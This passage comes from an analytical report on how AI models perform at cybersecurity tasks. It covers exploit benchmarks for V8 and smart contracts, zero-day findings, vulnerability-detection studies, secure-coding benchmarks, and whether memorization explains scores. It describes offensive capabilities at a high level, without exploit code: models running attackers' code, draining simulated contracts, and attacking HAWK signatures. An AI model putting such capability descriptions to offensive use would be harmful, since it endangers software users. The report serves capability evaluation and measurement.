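The two columns of scores measure slightly different things. For the older flaws, OpenAI combines five attempts and gives partial credit. A flaw counts in full if the model runs the attacker's code in any attempt, and otherwise it counts for the share of the 16 capabilities that the model demonstrated. Astra's 100% therefore means that it ran the attacker's code on all 41 flaws. Sol's 78.5% can include partial credit, such as 0.75 points for demonstrating 12 capabilities on a flaw, so it may have fully exploited fewer than 32 of the 41. For the new flaws, OpenAI describes the results as rates of running the attacker's code and does not mention partial credit.

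The scoring may differ in a second way, as OpenAI may have averaged several attempts per flaw. If each of the 20 flaws counted only as solved or unsolved, every score would be a multiple of 5%, but the scores are 39.0%, 5.5% and 11.5%. These equal 78, 11 and 23 out of 200, which would fit an average of ten attempts per flaw. OpenAI has not said that it did this, but an average is much harder to raise than a best-of-five score.

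If Astra succeeds in 39% of its attempts at every new flaw, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵), so a best-of-five score would be only 8 points below the old one. If Astra instead always succeeds on some flaws and never on the rest, extra attempts would not help, and the gap would remain at about 61 points. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. So if the new scores are averages, the change in scoring could explain almost all of Astra's gap or almost none of it. OpenAI could show how much it explains by publishing best-of-five results for the new flaws.

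### Why one gap cannot reveal the amount of recall

Even with identical scoring, three things could make a model do worse on the new flaws:

gap = recall + added difficulty + unattainable flaws

Recall is the number of points the model earned on the older flaws only because it had encountered them in training, which could include practice as well as reading. Lee and Brumley recommend ExploitBench as a training environment without excluding any of its flaws, so a developer could have run reinforcement learning on the same tasks used in the test. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

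Added difficulty is the number of points the model loses because the new tasks are harder. They probably are harder, because ExploitBench uses the V8 engine on its own, whereas OpenAI's version also includes official releases of Chrome for Linux. The new set may also offer fewer shortcuts of the kind Astra used on CVE-2023-6702, because people have had less time to find and publish other flaws in recent releases. Points lost for lack of those shortcuts would count as recall in the formula, although they have nothing to do with the flaw named in the task.

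OpenAI warns that the new set may contain unattainable flaws, which nobody could use to run code under the rules of the test, so a score of 100% may be impossible. With 20 flaws in the set, each unattainable one lowers the highest possible score by 5 percentage points.

Very different combinations give the same result for Astra. These numbers are invented:

| | Recall | Added difficulty | Unattainable flaws | Gap |
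|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly memory | 46 | 5 | 10 (two flaws) | 61 |
| Mostly difficulty | 6 | 40 | 15 (three flaws) | 61 |
| Mostly unattainable flaws | 0 | 6 | 55 (eleven flaws) | 61 |

There is one equation with three unknowns, and the scores do little to narrow the range of possible values. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, Astra must have succeeded at least once on at least eight of the new flaws, so at most 12 could be unattainable. But 12 unattainable flaws would account for 60 of the 61 points. Sol's gap doesn't help either, because recall and the added difficulty may account for different numbers of points in Sol's gap than in Astra's.

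Astra scored 39.0% on the new flaws, while Sol scored 11.5% even with looser limits. Neither model had read about these flaws, so remembering them cannot explain Astra's lead. Some of Astra's perfect score on the older flaws may come from memory, but the improvement from one model to the next appears to come mostly from either general ability or more security training.

Even this conclusion is shaky, because it rests on only 20 flaws. If we treat them as a random sample of V8 flaws, each solved or not, the 95% margin of error around Astra's score is 1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 20), or about 21 points, which puts the true rate between about 18% and 60%. Averaging over repeated attempts would narrow this range somewhat, because a flaw could then count as partly solved. Astra leads Sol by 27.5 points. If the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that lead is about 26 points, so the interval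 only just excludes zero. The margin is probably smaller, because both models faced the same flaws.

Reducing Astra's margin of error to 5 points would take about 370 flaws. There are enough new flaws if the test is not restricted to V8. Epoch AI (2026) counts around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs that notable organizations published in June 2026 alone. The bottleneck is preparing them, since each flaw in ExploitBench comes with nine builds of the engine and takes up about 80 gigabytes.

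### Adding a model that has read about the new flaws

A standard method called difference in differences could help to isolate recall. It requires a second model whose knowledge cutoff falls after the new flaws became public, for instance one trained on data up to the end of September 2026. This later model has had the chance to read about both sets, so memory should help it about equally on each. Its gap would then come only from added difficulty and unattainable flaws, and subtracting it from Astra's gap would leave recall:

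(recall + added difficulty + unattainable flaws) − (added difficulty + unattainable flaws) = recall

For example, if the later model scored 95% on the older flaws and 60% on the new ones, its gap would be 35 points. Astra's gap is 61 points, so memory's estimated contribution to Astra's score on the older flaws would be the difference, 26 points.

This works only if the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. Astra and Sol provide a rough check. Both have cutoffs before June, so if they also relied equally on memory for the older flaws, their gaps should match. The gaps differ by 6 points, or by 12 with the strict turn limit. An estimated recall effect of that size is therefore weak evidence of recall.

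Two other problems would make the estimate too low. Astra's score on the older flaws is already at the maximum, so any further advantage from memory would not show up. People also keep writing about a flaw for years, so a model trained shortly after the summer of 2026 would have seen much less about the new flaws than about those from 2024. Recall would therefore still explain some of that model's own gap.

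The models with published cutoffs do not yet allow the comparison. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, May 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1's training data could include reports of the June flaws but not of those from July and August. If the 20 flaws are spread evenly over the three months, only six or seven date from June, too few to measure anything. Fable's safeguards are another obstacle. When OpenAI compared Fable with its own models on ExploitGym, it used scores from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

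A developer could also run a cleaner experiment without waiting for a later model. It could pick ten of the 20 new flaws at random, train a copy of an existing model on everything published about those ten, and then test the copy on all 20. Random selection would spread the difficult and unattainable flaws evenly between the two halves, apart from chance. The difference between the copy's results on the two halves would measure recall directly, though this experiment would also need a larger set of flaws.

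### Twelve attacks on smart contracts

SCONE-bench applies the same idea to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The model must find a flaw without a patch to guide it and use the flaw to take the contract's funds in a simulation. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version with 12 attacks that became public after January 1, 2026. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

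All 12 contracts come from a collection of real attacks, so none of the flaws is impossible to exploit. That removes one of the three terms in the formula for the gap. It might also make the test easier than a random selection of flawed contracts, since a human attacker had already exploited each one. Cheng and colleagues do not give scores for older contracts, so the gap cannot be calculated. But the result does show that a model can succeed consistently without item recall.

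Cheng and colleagues chose January 1 as a date after the cutoffs of all the models they tested, but Claude Opus 4.7 may be an exception. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that this model's training data ran "up until January 2026", which could mean the start or the end of the month, so the data might include an attack from early January. Claude Opus 4.6's results don't raise this doubt because its cutoff is August 2025.

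The test also has only 12 tasks, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The dollar totals are even less informative, because they depend on how much money each contract happened to hold. Mythos Preview led in dollars largely because it was the only model to succeed on every contract, so its lead may come from one or two valuable ones.

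### Real software with no planted flaw

A zero-day has no public report or patch for the model to have read, so there is no need to compare dates. But it is hard to build a test from zero-days, because nobody can write an answer key for a flaw that hasn't been found.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive security skills, avoids this problem by setting a goal and letting the model choose how to reach it. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws, and it can check automatically or by inspection whether the model reached the goal. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). With this many challenges, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

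Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any of the seven in the top category, Elite. Sol's success rate rose slightly from easy to hard, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the predictions do not seem to match what is difficult for models. They may instead reflect what is difficult for human experts.

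The 86 solved challenges do not represent 86 zero-days, because some challenges can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic setup. In those cases, item recall is possible. Irregular describes three of the zero-days that Astra found. One let an attacker run commands on a server through a widely used database system. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users have. The third let a phone app with read-only access to text messages change or delete them.

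OpenAI's internal test, Sandbox Bench, consists of 22 challenges based on flaws in software similar to what OpenAI uses internally. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten challenges and Sol on one. Using zero-days is a slightly weaker guarantee here that the model hasn't seen the flaws, because OpenAI itself knew about them. Outsiders have to trust that none were included in the model's training tasks.

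SRE-Bench uses private software. Models have to work out what compiled programs do without seeing the source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt, and Sol solved 55.9%. The 262 tasks come from just 19 programs, so they provide less independent evidence than 262 unrelated tasks would. They also test whether models understand programs, not whether they can build exploits. Still, Astra's score shows that it can do very well on difficult security-related work without published solutions.

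Astra has also attacked well-defended software. Experts at OpenAI asked it to break into a browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours it had a working exploit for a browser build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. The operating system took less than 12 hours. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Resources may explain the difference, since OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. OpenAI, unlike Irregular, also gave the model access to the web, where it could look up any published technique.

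### The attack on HAWK

The zero-days so far are all mistakes in programs, but Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that Mythos Preview had also found a weakness in a mathematical scheme. Working with one researcher, the model found an attack that effectively halves the strength of the keys in HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had put it into use. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

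Item recall is an even less likely explanation here than for most zero-days. Many flaws in ordinary software stay hidden because nobody has looked for them, but experts had been looking for this kind of weakness in HAWK for two years and had strong reasons to publish any they found.

Pattern recall is also a less plausible explanation here than for a missing length check, because an attack on a signature scheme has to fit that scheme's mathematics. It is still possible, since cryptographers have published many attacks on other schemes, and new attacks often adapt old methods. Without knowing how far this attack departs from earlier ones and which ideas came from the researcher, we can treat the attack on HAWK as good evidence that a model can help produce a new security result, but as weaker evidence about where the model's skill came from.

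### What a zero-day rules out

People sometimes use zero-days to argue for transfer:

1. The model exploited a flaw that nobody had reported.
2. It therefore could not have remembered the flaw.
3. The skill must therefore come from general ability in programming and reasoning.

The second step is sound, with small exceptions. Somebody may have discussed the flaw in public without the maintainers noticing, or the developer may have known about it privately. The third step does not follow, because a new flaw can be a familiar mistake, such as a missing length check, in different code, and recalling the pattern may be enough to find it.

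The three zero-days that Irregular describes are all of familiar types. Two involve memory corruption, among the oldest and best-documented types of flaw, and the third is a failure to enforce a permission. Irregular reports that Astra found the phone flaw by taking apart the relevant system components and trying its attack on test data before using it on the real target. That takes much more than recognizing a pattern, but the model could have used a familiar pattern to decide where to look and general skill for the rest of the work.

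Security training is another possible source of this skill, since a model that has practised finding flaws and building exploits should also do well on flaws it has never seen. Given OpenAI's disclosed security training, we would expect both Astra's zero-days and its lead over Sol on the flaws from summer 2026, whether Astra's skill came from that training or from general improvement.

Zero-days would be more informative if researchers recorded how unusual each one was. Experts who did not know the results could rate how closely each flaw, and the exploit it requires, resembles those published before the model's cutoff. As the resemblance decreases, success should fall more steeply if the model mainly recalls patterns than if it reasons from general knowledge of programs. The study would also need to include flaws that the model missed. FrontierCyber cannot supply these because nobody knows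 what flaws, if any, exist in its 140 unsolved challenges. Sandbox Bench could, because OpenAI knows all 22 of its flaws, including the 12 that Astra failed to exploit.

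## Telling vulnerable code from safe code in unfamiliar programs

Most research on language models and vulnerabilities treats detection as classification, in which the model labels code as vulnerable or safe and sometimes also names the CWE type or the faulty lines. Classification is easier than building an exploit. It also takes few resources to test, so many studies exist. Several have tried to measure how much a model gains from having seen the code before, and their results seem to conflict.

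### Counting right and wrong alarms

A classifier can miss a flaw or raise a false alarm. Researchers describe its performance with four numbers:

- Recall is the share of vulnerable code that the model flags.
- Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are right.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe code that the model flags.

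Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, gave six general models the same 150 functions in C, Java and Python, of which 78 were vulnerable and 72 safe. The functions came from a test set for VulnLLM-R, a model trained specifically for this task. Here are the counts for two of the general models, along with an imaginary one that flags everything:

| | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
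|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 64 of 78 | 11 of 72 | 85% | 82% | 0.84 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 of 78 | 31 of 72 | 70% | 92% | 0.80 | 43% |
| Flag everything | 78 of 78 | 72 of 72 | 52% | 100% | 0.68 | 100% |

For Sonnet 4.6, precision is 72/(72 + 31), recall is 72/78 and the false-positive rate is 31/72. The published F1 scores are slightly lower, apparently because they average the F1 for vulnerable code with the F1 for safe code. F1 can mislead because a model with no skill still gets 0.68, as the last row shows.

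About half of this test set is vulnerable, whereas most functions in real software are safe. If 100 of a program's 10,000 functions were vulnerable, Sonnet 4.6 would flag 92 of them and about 4,300 safe functions at the rates in the table. Only 2% of the functions it flagged would be vulnerable. The figure for Codex 5.3 would be about 5%.

The six general models had false-positive rates from 15% to 46%. On C code, four of them caught at least 95% of the flaws, but at most 58% of their alarms were correct, so they were flagging nearly everything. Dahiya and colleagues conclude that security needs specialized models. They have an interest in this conclusion, because the best performer was their own specialized model, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. It judged 131 functions correctly, compared with 125 for Codex 5.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dahiya and colleagues also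 ran GPT-5.4 without its reasoning mode, which probably lowered its score.

### Why pairs are a stricter test

If the vulnerable and safe functions come from different sources, a model can score well by using clues unrelated to the flaw. The vulnerable functions might be longer, for example, or come mostly from one project. A stricter test includes each vulnerable function together with its patched version.

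The two versions of the name-badge program would differ only in the length check. A model that flags any copy into a fixed-size space would give the same answer for both and get one right. A model can score above 50% only if its answers depend on whether the length check is present.

Pairing the vulnerable and safe versions of a program also reduces the benefit of memorization. A model that has memorized only that the badge program had a flaw will flag both versions. Memorization helps only if it includes what the faulty version looked like.

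### A program that was never public

Another way to limit the effect of memorization is to use private code. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues (2025) used Teamscale, a commercial code-quality tool with more than 1.7 million lines of code. Two of the researchers work for its maker, CQSE. They collected 35 flaws that experts had confirmed and fixed but CQSE had never published. For comparison, they used 100 open-source Java projects with one published flaw each.

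Five models took both tests: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o. Each model received the pre-fix versions of files that programmers had changed to fix a flaw, and had to name the methods (Java's term for functions) that needed changing. A report counted as correct if it included at least one method that the programmers had changed, and as a false alarm otherwise.

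Average precision fell from 56% on the open-source projects to 34% on Teamscale, average recall fell from 67% to 45%, and F1 fell by about 20 points. All five models did worse on Teamscale, and the drop in precision was statistically significant for four of them.

Either contamination or a harder test would produce this pattern. Dozono and colleagues tried to make the sets comparable by sorting the flaws into two classes, access control and injection (where a program treats an attacker's input as instructions). F1 fell by an average of 27 points for access control and 16 for injection. But the open-source flaws in the access-control class are all of one narrow type, CWE-22, where a file name supplied by a user can lead outside the permitted folder. The Teamscale flaws have no CWE labels, and their access-control class could include many other kinds of mistake, so the two sets may be less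 alike in the class where F1 fell more.

The scoring adds more uncertainty because it counts a report of a real flaw as a false alarm if nobody has recorded that flaw. If Teamscale's files contained more unrecorded flaws than the open-source files did, precision would be lower on Teamscale regardless of what the models remembered.

Dozono and colleagues also compared the 81 open-source flaws recorded before 2023 with the 19 recorded later. F1 was lower on the later flaws for all five models, by 13 points on average, but only two models had any statistically significant drop. The researchers call the result inconclusive. The comparison was also a poor test of memorization, because 18 of the 19 later flaws date from 2023 and the models' knowledge cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to October 2024. The two Claude models' training data could have included material about nearly all of the later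 flaws.

### Old and new flaws in the Linux kernel

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) found that contamination gave no measurable advantage in a study of Linux kernel flaws. Its benchmark, CWE-Trace, includes the code before and after the fix for each of 417 flaws, giving 834 samples. Of these, 628 involve flaws from 2024 or earlier and 206 from 2025.

Two reviewers checked the samples and kept related code from other files when a flaw depended on it. In one case, a variable could store only true or false, although the program needed it to count. One file defined the variable and another used it, so someone reading only the second would see nothing wrong.

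Eight models with no extra training for the study averaged 44.3% accuracy on the older samples and 44.7% on those from 2025, with failures to answer counted as errors. The best overall score was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. These results don't suggest that the models benefited from training on text about the older flaws.

Models with similar scores near 50% made opposite errors. On the older samples, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the vulnerable code but classified only 4.5% of the patched code as safe. GPT-4.1-mini classified 93.6% of the patched code as safe but flagged only 5.7% of the vulnerable code. Both patterns persisted on the flaws from 2025 and when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for.

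The models were also poor at identifying the type of flaw. The best, StarCoder2, put 61.0% of the 2025 flaws into the correct broad family, but always choosing the most common family would have been right for 60.2%.

Zibaeirad and Vieira tested contamination more directly by fine-tuning three models on five public vulnerability datasets. About 60% of the older kernel flaws, matched by CVE number, appear in at least one of these datasets. The fine-tuned models showed no consistent advantage on the overlapping flaws. For example, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the LineVul dataset, improved by 33.2 points on flaws that overlapped with the training data and by 36.0 points on the rest.

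A matching CVE number does not mean that the model was trained on the flawed function. One fix can touch many functions, and the datasets attach the same CVE number to all of them while labeling most as safe. For the eight overlapping flaws verified in LineVul, the vulnerable function was only in the part of the dataset held back from training.

Zibaeirad and Vieira estimate that 84% of the 281 overlapping training samples gave a model nothing useful to memorize, but their counts do not support that figure. They add 88 samples with the wrong CWE type to 49 samples from LineVul, for a total of at most 137, or 49%. A model could also memorize that a function is vulnerable even if the label gives the wrong type. Their explanation could still account for part of the result, and they acknowledge that contamination may matter in other settings.

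### How both results can hold

A vague memory of a known flaw could help a model more in Dozono and colleagues' study than in the kernel test. Dozono and colleagues showed the models only files that contained a known flaw, and naming one correct method was enough. One of their open-source flaws is in a library for unpacking zip files. A model that vaguely remembered an unpacking problem in this library could have found the right method without much analysis. In the kernel test, a model with such a vague memory would flag both versions, gaining a point on one and losing a point on the other.

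The models differed too. Most in the kernel study were small, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. A small model may have been trained on text about a flaw without learning anything useful from it.

Familiarity with the functions a program calls could also help a model find flaws it has not memorized. Open-source programs often call public libraries that appear many times in training data. Teamscale presumably relies more on CQSE's own internal functions, and the models received only the files that the fix had changed. If those files don't show whether an internal function checks permissions, a model can't reliably classify the code that calls it as safe or vulnerable. That would reduce both precision and recall on private code. The kernel study kept familiarity with the surrounding code roughly constant, since both the old and the new flaws came from Linux.

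This could explain why the clearest drop came from changing the program, while the date comparisons showed no drop or an uncertain one. There is too little evidence to say how much of the 20 points comes from each cause. A better test would compare vulnerable and patched pairs from several private programs with open-source pairs of the same CWE types.

*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) found that overlap between training and test records raised scores, and that the gain disappeared on records that did not overlap. In bug fixing, a related task, *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that the drop in scores attributable to contamination shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. If vulnerability detection followed the same trend, the models that Dozono and colleagues tested would have relied on memory more than current models do. But the drop could also have shrunk because contamination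 has become harder to detect.

### Renaming the variables

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can check for memorization by altering the test code. If a model has memorized a function, small changes to the text may disrupt its answer, whereas a model that relies on what the code does should still answer correctly. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to eight open code models and 19 datasets, six of them for vulnerability detection.

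For tasks where the model reads code, they replaced variable names with random ones, which does not change what the program does. They created five levels, with more variables renamed at each, and collected three answers per level. If s₀ is the average score on the original code and s₁ to s₅ are the scores at the five levels, the sensitivity is the largest drop from one level to the next:

sensitivity = max (sₖ − sₖ₊₁), for k = 0 to 4

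Suppose the six scores are 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.42. The largest drop is from 0.75 to 0.45, so the sensitivity is 0.30. A gradual decline over the same range would give a much lower sensitivity. The method measures sudden drops because memorized answers tend to fail abruptly.

Five of the six vulnerability datasets had sensitivities of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The sixth, CVEFixes, a collection of published flaws and their patches, stayed below 0.1 for every model. Many researchers had suspected that models were trained on CVEFixes, so Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned general patterns of vulnerability instead of memorizing the entries.

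There are at least two other explanations for the low score. A model that calls everything vulnerable will also have a sensitivity of zero, because renaming variables never changes its answer. In the kernel study, some models came close to doing this. Djiré and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model that has seen many near-copies of an item might tolerate small changes to it without generalizing any further. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) found that 54% of the vulnerable and fixed pairs in CVEFixes were duplicates, by far the highest share among the seven datasets it examined.

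High sensitivity is ambiguous too. The model may have memorized the original code, or it may never have understood this kind of code well and relied on helpful variable names. The method can show that a model's answers are fragile, but other evidence is needed to explain why.

### Rewriting known flaws in Rust

*RustMizan* (2026) applies a similar method to newer models. It uses 42 known memory flaws in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent such errors. The researchers prepared 95 vulnerable and 78 patched samples, ranging from whole packages to single functions, and let the models explore, compile and run the code.

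Four models (Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) classified 56% to 65% of the samples correctly, while always answering "vulnerable" would score 54.9%. They were worse at locating the flaw, with F1 scores of 17% to 23% for naming the faulty lines. On the vulnerable samples, a Claude Opus model later scored about 40%, compared with 24% to 30% for the original four.

The researchers then rewrote the code without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. The average F1 for faulty lines changed by only 0.5 points, so they found no clear sign of contamination. To check that the method could detect memorization, they fine-tuned three open models on the original samples, which raised the models' F1 by 47 to 72 points. Most or all of that gain disappeared on the rewritten code.

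The check makes the result more convincing, but it tested only for memory of the samples' wording. A model that has read an explanation of a flaw may recognize it in other wording too. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that existing methods detect little evidence of even extensive contamination in advanced reasoning models, and warns that minor changes to a benchmark are inadequate. In one of the *RustMizan* logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled a CVE number and specific line numbers that were not in the prompt. So at least one model had some memory of these flaws, although memory didn't noticeably affect the averages.

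Misleading comments and variable names had a larger effect than neutral rewriting. They reduced the average F1 for faulty lines by 5.6 points, or about 27%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 23.2% to 12.8%. These models were relying partly on the comments and names, which is a weakness whether or not they had seen the code before.

### Security training that does not carry over

Models trained specifically on thousands of labeled vulnerabilities can also fail on unfamiliar code. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six small models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, on public vulnerability datasets. They tested each model first on a held-back part of its own dataset and then on BenchVul, an independent benchmark with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixed ones for each of 25 dangerous weakness types.

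UniXcoder was usually the strongest of the six models. When trained on the BigVul dataset, it had an accuracy of 0.776 on held-back BigVul data but only 0.519 on BenchVul, where guessing gives 0.5. It flagged about nine in ten BenchVul functions as vulnerable. When trained on CVEFixes instead, its accuracy was 0.713 on held-back data and 0.607 on BenchVul.

Poor data quality explains part of this. Earlier studies judged only 25% of BigVul's entries to be valid fixes. Li and colleagues also found that, after removing duplicates, the "vulnerable" and "fixed" functions were identical apart from spacing in 94% of the remaining pairs. A model trained on such data can still do well on the test data if it learns quirks that the training and test data share.

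Li and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, TitanVul, by using language models to filter seven public collections. UniXcoder trained on TitanVul scored 0.584 on held-out data and 0.767 on BenchVul. Data quality mattered more than quantity, since training on all the public data, deduplicated but without this filtering, gave only 0.647 on BenchVul.

Adding synthetic examples raised the BenchVul score further, to 0.874. This gain is hard to interpret because the system of language models that generated those examples also generated some of BenchVul's, and the trained model may have learned that system's style. TitanVul and the real examples in BenchVul also come from the same seven collections, so even with shared samples removed, BenchVul is not a fully independent test of TitanVul.

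The kernel study found similar problems with security training. None of its 15 fine-tuned models scored above 50.4% overall. Qwen3-4B improved from 11.9% to between 40% and 50%, mostly because it had often failed to give an answer before fine-tuning. The training did not teach it to tell flawed code from patched code.

These results apply to small models trained on labels. They are weaker evidence about large models trained with reinforcement learning to find flaws and confirm them by running the program.

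### Newer models and unpublished flaws

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested newer models in conditions closer to real use. They ran 24 combinations of model and software on a program that companies use to route requests to language models. The models could have seen the program's public code in training, but its flaws were unpublished at the time.

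Each model searched the code, then reviewed its own findings and discarded those it no longer classified as flaws. Further review of the remaining findings included an independent reading of the code and a test of whether each flaw was real. The share of security findings that failed this review or remained unresolved ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. It was 5.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.8% for Claude Opus 5.

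These figures can't be compared directly with the higher false-positive rates, 15% to 46%, that Dahiya and colleagues reported. A false-positive rate is the share of safe code wrongly flagged as vulnerable, and nobody knows how much of a real program is safe. The new figures are shares of the model's findings, so they are closer to 100% minus precision. About 94% of GPT-5.6 Sol's findings held up. The older models averaged 34% precision on Teamscale, but they could not explore the program or review their answers, and any real flaw they reported outside the known fix counted as a false positive.

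Recall is harder to measure without an answer key. The 24 combinations found 265 distinct security flaws over two runs each. The most productive combination, which used the open model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them, or 60%. True recall is lower if there were flaws that no combination found. During self-review, the models also discarded about 10% of the real flaws they had found, counting each flaw once per run.

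Galea Curmi and Wilde also varied the security guidance in the prompt. A minimal prompt only asked for vulnerabilities, while a fuller one listed categories of flaw and explained how to avoid false alarms. With the fuller prompt, the average number of security flaws found per run rose from 30.5 to 71.5 for GLM-5.1, but only from 80 to 86.5 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 seems to need less instruction in how to look for flaws, which could be due to general training or to OpenAI's security training.

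## Writing secure code, and remembering the published fix

A model that can detect a missing length check in someone else's program may still leave out the check when it writes its own. People often ask language models to code a feature without mentioning its security risks, so the prompts in secure-coding tests usually omit those risks too.

### One program, two scores

Suppose a gym asks a model for a web page where members can look up their receipts. The model writes a program that takes a receipt number and shows the receipt. A tester then tries two things:

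- Functional test: Maria logs in and asks for receipt 501, which is hers. The program shows it and passes.
- Security test: Maria asks for receipt 502, which belongs to another member. The program should refuse, but it shows the receipt and fails.

Adding one line to check that the receipt belongs to the person asking for it would fix this. The gym didn't ask for that check, and the page works for every honest member without it.

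Researchers therefore report two scores. The functional score is the share of tasks on which the program passes the functional tests, and the secure score is the share on which it passes both these and the security tests. The gap between the scores is the share of tasks on which the model wrote working but insecure code. Dividing the secure score by the functional score gives the share of working programs that are secure, which helps compare models that differ in programming ability.

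A security test can prove that a program is insecure, but a program that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks nobody thought to try. In BaxBench, a benchmark of 392 tasks, models write the server side of a web application, and security experts supply the attacks. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original tests, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Models had more trouble writing correct and secure programs with less popular web frameworks, which suggests that they rely partly on examples they have seen often.

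### Tasks made from old mistakes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from flaws that programmers had already fixed. They made each task in four steps:

1. Find a change that fixed a known vulnerability in an open-source Python project, along with the tests that programmers added to check the fix.
2. Go back to the version just before the fix and delete the flawed feature.
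3. Have a language model write a request for the missing feature that doesn't reveal the security problem.
4. Confirm that the original flawed code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, and that the fixed code passes both.

The model being tested then writes the feature again, inside projects that average 236,000 lines. The 186 tasks cover 79 CWE types. Because of the last step, the programmers who first wrote these features would score 100% for function and 0% for security. The secure score on SusVibes therefore measures how often a model avoids a mistake where a person made one. A low score doesn't mean that models write less secure code than people, or that most AI-written code is insecure.

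Some of these mistakes are subtle. One task was to write a function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. Claude Sonnet 4's version worked, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password, and the difference in response time could reveal which usernames exist. Someone with no security background could work out that a gym shouldn't show one member another member's receipt. But few programmers would think of response time as a leak unless they had read about it, so this task probably requires security knowledge as well as programming skill.

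*SecRepoBench* (2025) applies functional and security tests to a narrower job, completing missing code in existing projects.

### Has security risen along with functional correctness?

The newest SusVibes results come from Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code and so has an interest in low security scores. The table combines Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) with two posts from September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). SWE-agent, Cursor, Codex and Claude Code are programming harnesses. In every row except the first, Endor Labs counted a solution as a failure if it concluded that the model had copied or remembered the published fix.

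| Model and harness | Functional score | Secure score | Share of working programs that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
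| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Endor Labs has 200 tasks but excludes some whose security tests are too strict. Its percentages match fractions of 179, which suggests that it scored 179 tasks. With that many tasks, the margin of error on Fable 5.1's secure score is about 7 points, so the top three models are too close to rank.

The two scores rose mostly at different times. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the functional score rose by 30 points and the secure score by 3. From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, the functional score rose by 2 points and the secure score by 26. So better programming did not automatically bring better security, at least at first.

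The later rise is harder to interpret. It could come from security training, which OpenAI and Anthropic have each given to at least some models. It could also come from general improvement that the functional tests no longer capture, because a model that already passes 85% of them has little room to score higher. The harness also affects functional scores. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in Cursor but only 62.6% in Codex, while its secure score hardly differed (24.0% and 22.4%).

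Zhao and colleagues' own tests of four older models also show that skill at programming and skill at writing secure code can differ. On the tasks that all four models solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest at programming, wrote secure code for 30.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest, did so for 18.3%. But Gemini solved at most 37 of the 186 tasks in any harness, so this comparison covers a few dozen tasks at most.

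### Veracode's repeated test

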